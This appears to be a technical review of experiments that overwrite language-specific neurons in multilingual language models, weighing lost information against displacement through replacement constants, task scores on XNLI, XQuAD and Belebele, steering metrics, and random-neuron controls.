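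Hindi scores on XNLI show the same pattern. In Mistral, replacing the Hindi LAPE neurons' activations with P95 gave 66.6% accuracy, and accuracy rose steadily as the constant fell: 66.9% at P90, 67.8% at P75, 69.8% at the mean, 71.0% at P25, 72.4% at P10 and 73.0% at P5. Replacing them with zero gave 74.9%, which fits the same trend.

The Mistral scores for the other two languages are also consistent with zero being near the bottom of the neurons' range, but not below it. At zero, the Vietnamese score is 13, between the scores at P10 and P25, and the Chinese score is 14, between those at P5 and P10.

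On this reading, the model can answer questions in Vietnamese and Hindi when the neurons are fixed at a level typical of that language, but not when they fall to the level of another language. The neurons would mainly supply a steady signal, perhaps "this text is Hindi", rather than information about the particular passage or question. Losing that signal would remove information that matters for the task, but a neuron could carry it without being polysemantic. This would also explain why setting the neurons to zero hardly affects XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels, not produce an answer in Hindi.

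Another possible explanation is that information still passes through u_i. If the overwrites were at the gate site, a positive constant would leave the gate open and let through u_i, which varies with the text, whereas zero would block it. The scores cannot distinguish this from a steady language signal. Overwriting the neurons' products with their means could distinguish the two, because it keeps the average contribution but removes the variation in both factors.

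In the Chinese rows, scores are highest at moderately low values and fall on both sides. Displacement should produce this curve, since every constant removes the same information from the gate. But even with the best constants, exact match is 23 points below baseline in Llama and 12 points below in Mistral. The Llama results for zero and P10 also warrant some caution because they are identical in both exact match (33) and F1 (63.2), which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

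### Answers that are almost right

The losses on Chinese look much smaller in F1 than in exact match. In Llama, replacement with the mean cut exact match by 82%, from 56 to 10, but F1 by only 19%, from 77.5 to 62.8. In Mistral, it cut exact match from 47 to 24, but F1 only from 74.9 to 74.0.

The two measures together show how close the inexact answers are. Each exact answer has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 of the remaining answers is

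`partial credit = (F1 − exact match) / (100 − exact match)`

For Llama in Chinese with no overwrite, this is (77.5 − 56) / 44, or 0.49. The table compares several overwrites on XQuAD:

| Overwrite | Exact match | F1 | Partial credit for inexact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LAPE, Chinese, mean | 56 → 10 | 77.5 → 62.8 | 0.49 → 0.59 |
| Llama, LAPE, Chinese, P90 | 56 → 3 | 77.5 → 56.1 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
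| Mistral, LAPE, Chinese, P90 | 47 → 0 | 74.9 → 61.6 | 0.53 → 0.62 |
| Mistral, LAPE, Vietnamese, zero | 39 → 13 | 74.6 → 45.0 | 0.58 → 0.37 |
| Mistral, 90p, Vietnamese, P10 | 39 → 0 | 74.6 → 6.5 | 0.58 → 0.07 |

Partial credit went up in the three Chinese rows, evidently because many answers that had been exact became nearly exact and joined the inexact group with high scores. If the answers that were already inexact in Llama still had an average F1 of 0.49 under mean replacement, then the answers that stopped being exact, 46% of the total, must have averaged about 0.68.

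Mistral's result at P90 is odder. Almost no answer was exactly right, yet the average overlap with the reference was still 62%. Random failures of comprehension would leave some answers intact and make others completely wrong. A score of zero requires something to go slightly wrong nearly every time, even when the answer is only a year or a name. A habit of adding a few characters would do it. If the correct answer has four characters and the model writes those four plus two more, it scores zero on exact match and 2 × 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.8, on F1. (Chinese is written without spaces, so the F1 scores must come from comparing characters or other short pieces. A comparison of whole words separated by spaces would give almost no partial credit.)

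The model would then still have found the right place in the passage, and the overwrite would have changed how it wrote the answer. This weakens the one apparent case of lost task information, in Chinese, but does not rule it out, because F1 in Llama still fell by about 10 points under the best constant. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether they had extra characters, a different script or the wrong content.

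The two Vietnamese rows show either real damage to the content or answers so long that the right words make up only a small part of them. With the 90p neurons set to P10, Mistral's answers had almost nothing in common with the references. A change in style could not explain this, and neither could the loss of information that the task needs, because setting the neurons to zero was harmless.

### Where the percentiles were recorded

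An appendix lists each model's average activation statistics in five languages. On Vietnamese text, Llama has a mean of −0.26 and a P10 of −0.67, while Mistral has a mean of −0.40 and a P10 of −1.02. The figures hardly vary by language, so they are probably averages over all neurons, not just the language-specific ones.

Even Mistral's mean is below SiLU's minimum of about −0.28, so these activations are not gate outputs. They do not look like products either. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*. Those states, including the products inside the feed-forward blocks, had a sharp peak and an average of zero. The statistics here are well off centre, with a 5th percentile of −0.78 and a 95th of 0.30 in Llama on Vietnamese.

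The values that enter SiLU match the statistics from Mondal and colleagues much better. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Channels*, found that about 70% of these values are negative in LLaMA-2. In the statistics from Mondal and colleagues, P75 is just below zero and P90 is above it in both models, so somewhat more than three quarters of the values are negative. Mondal and colleagues therefore almost certainly recorded the activations before SiLU.

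Where they wrote the replacements is less certain. If they wrote them before SiLU as well, the function would have squeezed them into the normal range. If they wrote them after it, the gate outputs would have been equal to the recorded values, including the impossible ones. The next table compares the two possibilities for Mistral in Vietnamese, using the average neuron, with the XNLI scores for the 90p neurons underneath:

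| | P5 | P10 | P25 | Mean | P75 | Zero | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate output if written after SiLU | −1.20 | −1.02 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gate output if written before SiLU | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |
| XNLI accuracy | 37.4 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 67.4 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 81.1 |

The scores fit the first row better. Accuracy falls steeply as the value drops below zero, and by P25 the model has lost most of its margin above chance. If the replacements were made before SiLU, the mean and P90 would put the gate output about equally far from zero, at −0.16 and 0.14, but the mean lowered accuracy by 13 points and P90 did not lower it. The XQuAD results for Chinese are also hard to reconcile with the second row. F1 was 45.6 at P25 and 8.5 at P5, although the gate outputs would differ by only about 0.04.

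This is not proof, because the 90p neurons may have a wider range than the average neuron, and a small shift in thousands of neurons could push a model over a threshold. Reading the code that performed the overwrite would settle the question.

If the experiment replaced activations after SiLU, then P5, P10 and P25 set the average neuron's gate output to values the model can never produce, and in Mistral the mean did too. Such values reverse the neuron's contribution when its gate would have been open and make it add a large amount when the gate would have been closed. The collapse at P10 would then mostly result from these impossible values. They would also explain why the mean did more damage than P90 in Mistral, which is otherwise surprising because the mean should usually be closer than P90 to the neurons' real activations.

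If the replacement values went in before SiLU, each gate output was realistic on its own, but "replacement with the mean" is a misleading name for the procedure. A recorded mean of −0.40 gives a gate output of −0.16, which is typical of a closed gate, and the true mean of the gate's outputs would normally be higher. The experiment would therefore have been closer to shutting these neurons off than to holding them at their average activity.

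The results at zero are the same whether activations were replaced before or after SiLU, since SiLU(0) = 0. The comparison between P10 and P90 in Mistral doesn't depend on this either, because both replacements held the gate at a constant value in either case.

The choice of reference text is a smaller concern. Mondal and colleagues list their use of Wikipedia as a limitation because activations on Wikipedia may not reflect how the neurons behave during a task. But the XQuAD passages come from Wikipedia, while XNLI draws on sources such as fiction and conversation. If a mismatch with the reference text were the main problem, performance should have suffered more on XNLI than on XQuAD, but on the whole it suffered less.

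### Perplexity and fine-tuning

Mondal and colleagues also measured how zeroing one language's neurons affects the prediction of text in each language. They define the perplexity change as

`PPXC(i, j) = perplexity on language j with language i's neurons at zero − perplexity on language j`

A high PPXC(hi, hi) means the model needs its Hindi neurons to predict Hindi text, and a high PPXC(hi, ur) means it needs them for Urdu too. The paper reports that zeroing neurons raised perplexity significantly without a corresponding drop in task performance.

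This is a fair description of the XNLI results, since worse spelling or word choice raises perplexity without affecting inference. It is wrong for XQuAD with LAPE neurons, where exact match fell by a fifth to two thirds. Of the two tasks, only XQuAD requires the model to produce text in the language, and only its results worsened along with perplexity.

They also tried to improve the models by fine-tuning the English neurons, the test-language neurons, or both. In Llama with LAPE, this gave XNLI scores of 80.1 to 80.2 in Vietnamese, 74.9 in Hindi and 69.8 to 70.0 in Urdu, compared with 80.5, 75.0 and 70.0 without fine-tuning. Overwriting the neurons after fine-tuning had about the same effect as before. For example, the Vietnamese score fell to 79.6 with the mean and 78.0 with P10.

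To check whether the choice of neurons mattered, they fine-tuned ten random neurons in each layer. Llama scored 80.1, 74.8 and 69.8, practically the same as with the language-specific neurons. They suggest that the models had already learned what they needed for the task through the LoRA matrices in the attention layers. If so, the result is weak evidence about what information the neurons carry. A neuron can be essential to a task even if training it further doesn't improve performance. The learning rate for XNLI was also only 10⁻⁶, which may have changed the neurons little.

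Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few languages and datasets, left out attention, and did not try other fine-tuning methods. A more serious problem for their explanation is that the task results have no comparison group. They fine-tuned random neurons but did not test the effect of overwriting them. They measured perplexity across languages but did not report, for instance, how a Vietnamese XNLI score changes when the Hindi neurons are overwritten. *Language Arithmetics*, which compared 21 languages, assigned 781 of Llama 3.1's roughly 459,000 neurons to Hindi and 681 to Chinese. If overwriting random sets of a similar size in the same layers, with activations shifted equally far, lowered the scores just as much, the damage would have nothing to do with what language-specific neurons carry.

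## Overwriting with medians and maxima on other models and tasks

Mondal and colleagues studied two models, and the damage they measured depended heavily on which constant replaced the activations. Other researchers have overwritten language-specific neurons in more than a dozen other models, usually to make a model write in a particular language. They mostly use medians and maxima, which hold the neurons at or somewhat above their normal level in that language. These constants remove the gate's variation just as P10 does, so scores should also fall if tasks depend on that variation.

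### The constants and how well they steer

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. They used Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and SeaLLMs-v3 (1.5 and 7 billion), a family trained mainly on Southeast Asian languages. They selected neurons for eighteen languages with LAPE, using the same thresholds as Tang and colleagues, and overwrote the gate's output.

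To get the constants, they averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each sentence in a sample, then took the highest or the median of these averages. The maximum can therefore be far below the neuron's highest activation on a single token. If a neuron's sentence averages run from 0.4 to 1.1, with a median of 0.7, the two constants are 1.1 and 0.7, even if the neuron reaches 5 on some tokens.

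They also tried overwriting activations with zero, with the highest activation on any token in the test sentence, and, apparently, with the 10th percentile of the activations in that sentence.

To compare the constants, they gave the smaller model in each family facts to complete, such as "Madrid is the capital city of". They measured how much the model favoured the right answer in the target language over the right answer in the prompt's language:

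`δ = log p(answer in target language) − log p(answer in prompt's language)`

Their steering score is the share of prompts on which δ rises after they overwrite the target language's neurons.

| Constant | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Maximum of sentence averages | 92% |
| Median of sentence averages | 91% |
| Highest activation in the test sentence | 74% |
| The same value, added instead of replacing | 73% |
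| Zero | 41% |
| P10 | 16% |

For Indonesian prompts alone, the reported averages are 89% to 92% for the maximum and 10% to 18% for P10. These are slightly too low because they are totals for fourteen target languages divided by fifteen. Dividing by fourteen gives 96% to 99% for the maximum and 10% to 19% for P10.

Constants taken from the test sentence work less well because the target language's neurons are mostly inactive on a sentence in another language. In Qwen2.5, overwriting with the highest activation from an Indonesian prompt shifted the answer towards Tamil only 1% of the time.

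A score below 50% means the overwrite usually moved the answer away from the target language. P10 did this much more consistently than zero, even though a SiLU gate's P10 cannot fall below about −0.28. The score counts only the direction of each shift, so small shifts can produce a low score if they consistently move the answer away from the language. A negative gate reverses the neuron's usual contribution, so P10 makes the neuron push the answer away from the language, whereas zero only removes its contribution.

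### Accuracy with a language's own neurons and with another's

Rahmanisa and colleagues then set the neurons to their maximum and measured accuracy on three tasks. Include-lite consists of exam questions with four options. In XCOPA, the model picks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a situation, and in XWinograd, it picks which of two options an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both XCOPA and XWinograd.

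The table shows the average change in percentage points from overwriting the neurons of the test's language ("own") or those of another language ("other").

| Model | Include-lite: own | Include-lite: other | XWinograd: own | XWinograd: other | XCOPA: own | XCOPA: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −7.2 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
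| Gemma 2 2B | +0.3 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −5.5 | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| SeaLLMs 1.5B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −6.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| SeaLLMs 7B | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.3 | −6.7 | −0.4 | −5.5 |

Overwriting the tested language's own neurons changes average scores by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while overwriting another language's neurons lowers XWinograd scores by 3.4 to 7.2 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, that drop is about 27% of its margin above chance, but it loses practically nothing when the tested language's own neurons are overwritten.

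If lost variation caused most of the damage, we would expect the reverse. In a Japanese test, the Japanese neurons are often active, so holding them constant removes a lot of variation. The Russian neurons are mostly quiet on Japanese text, so holding them constant removes little variation but moves them far from their usual values, and this larger shift goes with more damage.

This argument has a gap, because a neuron that is usually inactive could still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active. Setting another language's neurons to zero would test this, but Rahmanisa and colleagues report accuracy only for replacing them with the maximum and the median.

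Include-lite scores barely change in either case, possibly because of the format. A model can answer its exam questions with a letter, whereas evaluations of XWinograd and XCOPA usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to two pieces of text in the test language. Steering towards another language would disturb that comparison more than the choice of a letter.

The own-language results count against the claim that these neurons carry a lot of other information that the tasks need. The neurons may carry little of it, or other neurons may carry enough to make up for the loss. Information could also still pass through u_i, because the overwrite was at the gate site.

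A change close to zero can also be the sum of a gain and a loss. Setting neurons to constants typical of Japanese gives the model evidence that the text is Japanese, which may help if it has not clearly identified the language. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that setting a language's own neurons to their maximum modestly lowered perplexity in most languages. The overwrite removed variation, so the improvement must have come from the level at which it held the neurons. If that level raised a model's accuracy on a task by two points and the lost variation lowered it by two, accuracy would not change.

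### What the averages can hide

Rahmanisa and colleagues report gains of up to 10% for individual languages, although no own-language average exceeds 1.3 points. Losses in individual languages could be just as hard to see in the averages. If accuracy fell by 10 points in one of Include-lite's thirteen languages and didn't change in the others, the average would fall by less than 0.8 points.

Overwriting with zero had an average steering score of 41%, but this average obscures large differences between languages. With Indonesian prompts, the score was 0% for Tamil and 84% to 100% for English, depending on the model.

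Another problem with XCOPA is that models often scored close to chance before any overwrite, so they had little accuracy to lose. Across six models and eleven languages, 29 of the 66 scores without an overwrite were below 55%. Qwen2.5 7B scored between 49.0% and 53.4% in Estonian, Haitian Creole, Quechua and Swahili. If overwriting other languages' neurons did not lower its scores in these four languages, its average loss of 6.0 points across all eleven languages implies an average loss of about 9.4 points in the other seven.

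Low starting scores also make some gains hard to interpret. Rahmanisa and colleagues highlight improvements on XCOPA in Quechua, Estonian, Swahili and Tamil, particularly in SeaLLMs. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 50.0%, 50.8%, 53.4% and 57.6% in these languages. With 500 questions per language, these scores have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The French XWinograd test has only 83 sentences, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.2 points.

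### Less specific neurons

Rahmanisa and colleagues selected neurons whose activation was above zero on every sentence in a language, whether or not they were also active in other languages. Setting these neurons to their maximum activation ruined translation from English, even when the prompt named the target language. BLEU scores the overlap between a translation and a reference from 0 to 100. For French, it fell from 23.6 to 0.2 in SeaLLMs 1.5B and from 14.0 to 0.1 in Qwen2.5 0.5B.

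They conclude that more specific neurons give better results. But the two sets also differ greatly in size. For French, the less specific set was about 20 times as large as the LAPE set in SeaLLMs 1.5B and 28 times as large in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Overwriting the larger set removes far more variation and, as with P90, forces an unusual combination of activations on the model. To test whether specificity matters, researchers would need to compare sets of equal size.

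The collapse is not good evidence about polysemanticity either, because a neuron that is active on text in many languages could respond to just one feature they share, such as the end of a sentence.

### Why a model can change language and still do worse

Kojima and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that overwriting neurons with fixed values can change the language a model writes in. For each language, they set each of the 2,000 neurons selected by their average-precision rule to its median on texts in that language. The models generated 100 texts from only a start marker. The average share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M, from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B and from 15% to 36% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

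A constant can steer the output language because the language usually stays the same from one word to the next, but it cannot supply the content, which changes with every word. Successful steering therefore shows that the activation level of these neurons affects the language, but not whether a task also depends on how their activations vary.

Overwriting neurons does not guarantee useful text either. In one example, XGLM-564M wrote in Spanish after the overwrite, but produced only a list of South American countries, several of them repeated. This output could pass a language detector, though a model this small might have written something similar anyway. When Kojima and colleagues overwrote many more than about 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, the text became incoherent.

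The steering score δ that Rahmanisa and colleagues use can also rise when a model becomes less likely to give the right answer in either language. Suppose a model gives the right English answer a probability of 0.60 and its translation 0.01, and an overwrite lowers these to 0.05 and 0.005. δ rises from −4.1 to −2.3, which counts as a success, although the combined probability of the two right answers has fallen from 0.61 to 0.055.

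Something like this happened with the prompt about Madrid. Overwriting the Chinese neurons reduced the probability of "Spain" from 76% to 0.05%, but the first token of the Chinese answer rose only from 4,053rd to 149th place. (The model might still have produced the Chinese word from different tokens.) Overwriting the Dutch neurons raised the first token of "Spanje" from 19th to fourth place, but "Spain" was still the most likely answer, at 61%.

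Translation tests separate steering from damage better, because the prompt can either name the target language or leave it out. Kojima and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate 100 English sentences with its German neurons fixed at their median activations. When the prompt did not name a language, this raised the share of output in German from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. When the prompt asked for German, the same replacement raised the share only from 96% to 99% and lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Steering can improve little when the prompt already names the language, so the damage is easier to see.

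Rahmanisa and colleagues made the same comparison with LAPE neurons at their maximum. These are the BLEU scores for French:

| Model | French named | French not named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 13.9 → 14.0 | 0.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2 → 27.1 | 13.8 → 28.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.5 → 25.3 | 0.8 → 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9 → 37.7 | 0.6 → 4.5 |
| SeaLLMs 1.5B | 18.2 → 18.4 | 1.4 → 19.8 |
| SeaLLMs 7B | 30.5 → 29.1 | 0.3 → 25.0 |

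When the prompt named French, overwriting the French neurons with a constant barely changed translation quality in both Qwen2.5 models and the smaller SeaLLMs model. A good translation depends on almost every word of the source, so the gate variation in these neurons can't have carried much information that the rest of the model lacked. Gemma 2 9B, however, lost 4.2 points, a tenth of its score.

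The larger loss in LLaMA-2 could mean that its German neurons carried information about the sentence. But Kojima and colleagues overwrote a broader set of neurons, which may also have disturbed attention. And because the prompt and the source sentence were in English, a German median would have been an unusual value for the neurons while the model was reading that text.

### Models with an explicit language instruction

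In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried median replacement in models trained to follow instructions. They used the average-precision rule to select neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the multilingual model BLOOMZ and two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The models answered questions and summarised news articles in six languages, and every prompt named the language to use.

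The paper reports that, on average, the overwrites reduced output in the wrong language by 0.83% and improved task performance by 0.1%. A simple average of the 48 changes in its main table gives a reduction of about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from two results for BLOOMZ in Japanese. Without them, the reduction is about 0.8 points and the improvement about 0.1, close to the reported figures.

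The averages combine results that differ widely. The performance measure here is ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of a reference text appears in the output in the same order.

| Model, language and task | Output in wrong language | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, Japanese, questions | 72% → 25% | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| BLOOMZ, Japanese, summaries | 85% → 46% | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| BLOOMZ, Indonesian, summaries | 13% → 34% | 0.19 → 0.14 |
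| Llama 2 13B, Chinese, questions | 44% → 36% | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chinese, summaries | 18% → 31% | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, Japanese, questions | 7% → 2% | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B, Hindi, summaries | 0% → 0% | 0.21 → 0.20 |

In most of these rows, ROUGE-L rises and falls with the proportion of output in the right language, as expected, since an answer in the wrong language shares few words with the reference. A drop in the score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lost information about the question or article.

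The test is cleaner for Llama 3 in Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian, where at most 1% of its output was in the wrong language before or after the overwrite. Of its eight ROUGE-L scores in these languages, four fell by 0.01 and four did not change. Any damage to the content was therefore small, as far as word overlap can measure it.

Steering often failed because the overwrite made words in the target language more likely, but not the most likely. Xie and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so a word that rose from tenth to second place would still not appear. In a preliminary test on Japanese summaries with Llama 2 7B, median replacement of LAPE neurons corrected the language of only 0.1% of outputs. This is compatible with steering scores above 90%, because those scores count any shift towards the target language.

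Xie and colleagues also argue that the neurons affect content as well as language. They compared Llama 3's answers to 400 Japanese questions before and after the overwrite, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. By this measure, 94% of the answers changed substantially, and most of those stayed in the same language. 19% became clearly more similar to the reference answers, and 18% became clearly less similar.

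These changes do not establish that the neurons carry information about content. A language model generates each word based on the ones before it, so a slight disturbance that changes one early word can change the rest of the answer. The nearly equal numbers of better and worse answers also look more like the effect of a disturbance than the loss of something the model needed. Overwriting random neurons might have changed just as many answers, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

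## Controls that separate lost information from displacement

A drop in a Hindi test score after overwriting Hindi neurons could have any of four causes. These causes would produce different results on other tasks and languages, and with other neurons and replacement constants, so a researcher can test them against each other.

| Cause of the fall | Comparison that tests it | Expected result if this is the cause |
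|---|---|---|
| The neurons carried features of the task, such as negation | Other Hindi tasks, and several constants | Tasks that use the feature suffer under every constant, while other Hindi tasks do not |
| The neurons carried language information that the model needs to process the text | The same task in other languages | Most Hindi tasks suffer, while other languages do not |
| The value signalled the wrong language | Several constants on the same neurons | The score recovers under a constant that is normal for Hindi |
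| The value pushed the network into an unusual state | Random neurons in the same layers, displaced equally far | Random neurons do similar damage, in every language |

Mondal and colleagues tried several constants on two kinds of task, but did not overwrite random neurons or check task scores in other languages.

If a neuron is near zero on every language except Hindi, setting it to zero both removes the Hindi signal and gives the neuron the value it has on other languages. It is then hard to tell whether any effect comes from missing or false language information. The two causes are easier to separate when zero is an ordinary value for the neuron in its own language, as it is for many English neurons.

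### Random neurons

The simplest control overwrites the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Matching the layers matters because a neuron in the last layer affects the next-word prediction almost directly, while a change in an early layer can still be diluted or corrected by later layers.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used this control for neurons linked to grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Disabling 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect on perplexity.

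Overwriting random neurons can also lower accuracy. The three random sets that Le and Li tried lowered English accuracy by 0.9, 2.0 and 3.3 points. This spread is a reason to draw several sets and report how much the results vary.

Even a control that uses random neurons from the same layer does not match the size of the change. Setting a typical, nearly closed gate to zero barely changes it, but zeroing a French neuron that averages 1.13 on French text moves it by more than one unit. If zeroing the random neurons does less damage, they may have carried less information, or the overwrite may have disturbed them less.

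### Moving random neurons equally far

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* closes much of this gap. Its selection rule compares the full range of a neuron's gate activations in each pair of languages, using the overlap coefficient:

`overlap(k, k') = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k'(v)) dv`

Here p_k(v) is the density of activation v on text in language k. The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if its activations never coincide. An invented neuron with only three ranges of activation shows how it works:

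| Gate activation | French | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 10% | 80% | 75% |
| 0 to 1 | 20% | 15% | 17% |
| Above 1 | 70% | 5% | 8% |

The overlap of French and English is the sum of the smaller share in each row, 10% + 15% + 5%, or 0.30. French and Spanish overlap by 0.35, and English and Spanish by 0.95. The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. Here French is in a group of its own, and its largest overlap with the other two languages is 0.35. This is below the cut-off of 0.40 used for Llama-3.1-8B, so the neuron would count as a French neuron.

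Unlike LAPE, the rule can find neurons whose activation is unusually low in one language, or positive in every language but at different levels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rule selected 2,972 neurons that distinguish a single language and 654 that distinguish a group of two or three.

Setting the single-language neurons to their means over the other six languages lowered Belebele accuracy by 4.94 points in the neurons' own language and raised it by 0.02 in the others. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in each of five languages, accuracy fell by 9.44 points in the neurons' own language and 0.18 in the others.

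Few answers switched between right and wrong in languages other than the neurons' own, so the near-zero average change there does not come from large gains and losses cancelling out. Of the 37,800 Belebele answers in those languages, 153 went from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right, which is fewer than one in a hundred. In the neurons' own languages, 612 of the 6,300 answers went from right to wrong and 301 from wrong to right, or about one in seven.

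To test whether displacement alone could have this effect, the study drew random neurons from outside all the selected sets, with the same number in each layer. It moved each one away from its mean on the target language, in the same direction and by the same number of standard deviations as the matching language neuron. The table shows the rise in NLL for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text in the target language.

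| Language | Neurons | Displacement (standard deviations) | NLL rise, language neurons | NLL rise, random neurons | Belebele fall | MGSM fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 1.61 | 1.466 | 0.010 | 6.56 | 12.00 |
| Chinese | 27 | 1.85 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.11 | −0.40 |
| French | 780 | 2.12 | 1.208 | 0.021 | 5.00 | 11.60 |
| Spanish | 616 | 2.05 | 1.843 | 0.014 | 7.11 | 8.80 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 1.91 | 1.662 | 0.007 | 6.78 | – |
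| Indonesian | 915 | 2.04 | 0.605 | 0.028 | 2.44 | – |
| Japanese | 247 | 2.17 | 1.596 | 0.010 | 6.56 | 15.20 |
| Average | | | 1.198 | 0.013 | 4.94 | 9.44 |

On average, random neurons did about 1% as much damage as the language neurons. The damage was 0.013 in both the target language and the others, and halving the displacement reduced it to 0.006. The control gave similar results in SmolLM3-3B, with a rise of 0.010 for random neurons compared with 1.395 for the language neurons.

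This largely rules out the idea that any disturbance of this size, in these layers, would do the same harm. However, the study reports the control only for text prediction, so we do not know how changing the random neurons would have affected Belebele or MGSM. Shifting neurons by the same number of standard deviations also may not change the network equally. If a random neuron's activations vary much less than a French neuron's, two standard deviations is a much smaller shift for it.

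Another result from the same study makes this second limit less worrying. Ranking neurons by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart their distributions are in raw units, favours neurons with large activations. Overwriting an equal number of these neurons raised NLL by only 0.62, about half as much as overwriting the neurons with low overlap, even though their means probably moved further.

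A stricter control would match the size of the change that reaches the residual stream. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) did this for steering by adding either a language direction or a random direction of equal length to a small Qwen model's hidden states. The direction from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random direction. For neurons, a researcher could scale the random overwrites until they changed each block's output by the same average distance as the overwrites being tested.

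### Equal distance, different states

Two overwrites can move a network equally far and still leave it in very different states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' activations always stay within a circle of radius 1, so each neuron can reach 1 only when the other is at 0. If the state is (0, 1), overwriting the first neuron with 1 changes it to (1, 1). That point is 1.41 from the centre, so the network never produces it on its own, even though each value is within its neuron's normal range.

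Such a state may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate parts of the network that ordinary text never uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted artificial pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can detect this. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence but could become active when an intervention put later layers in an unusual state. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had succeeded because of them.

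Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention detected the problem poorly. The standard score for detectors is AUROC, the chance that a case with the problem ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", and no higher than 0.62 on any task.

Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream, in which they limited every later neuron to its range on natural text with the same answer and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When only the combination of values was abnormal, the score was lower, at 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

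The same check could help explain a fall in accuracy, although Liu and Chen did not use it for that. If a Hindi score recovers when later neurons are kept within their normal ranges, abnormal activity in those neurons caused part of the fall. If the score does not recover, an unusual combination of individually normal activations could still be responsible.

### Why zero spares English

Setting the 188 English neurons to zero raised NLL on English text by only 0.011, while setting them to their mean on the other languages raised it by 1.466. On English text, these neurons' mean activations are on average only 0.50 standard deviations from zero, and 70% of these means are negative. For the other six languages, the neurons' means on their own language are 1.76 to 2.03 standard deviations from zero.

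Zero is therefore an ordinary value for these neurons on English text. Their mean on the other languages is 1.61 standard deviations from their English mean, and it signals that the text is not English.

A steering test supports this reading. The study set English neurons to their mean on other languages while activating the neurons of a target language. Replacing the English neurons whose activations are negative on English produced output in the target language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for those whose activations are positive. Using the same number of negative neurons as positive ones still gave 76%, so the number of neurons does not explain the difference.

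The English neurons also provide a test of removing variation from open gates. Their gates average about 0.69 on French or Japanese text, and the overwrite holds them very close to that level. Across all seven sets of neurons, NLL in other languages rose by an average of 0.006. Even if the English neurons caused the entire rise, their average would be only about 0.04, unless overwriting another set improved predictions. The model could therefore predict text in these languages almost as well without the variation in 188 often-active gates, though information could still pass through the other factor in each neuron's product.

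### What selective damage shows

Overwriting these neurons causes large damage in one language and almost none in the others, while overwriting random neurons causes almost none. This is good evidence that these neurons affect how the model handles that language. It is not evidence that they are polysemantic, because a neuron that responded only to the feature "this text is French" would produce the same pattern.

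The result is weak evidence against one kind of polysemanticity. If the French neurons also carried arithmetic features that the model uses in every language, overwriting them should have lowered Spanish MGSM scores. But the test is not very sensitive, because French neurons are nearly inactive on the other languages, and the replacement value is their average activation on those languages. The test also cannot detect a second feature that occurs only in French, such as the negation "ne … pas".

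The study scores Belebele by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option and picking the option with the highest total. If an overwrite raises NLL by 1.466 on every token, the total drops by 4.4 for an option with three tokens and by 11.7 for one with eight. The model would then choose short options more often, even if it understood the passage as well as before. Asking for the letter of the answer instead would avoid this.

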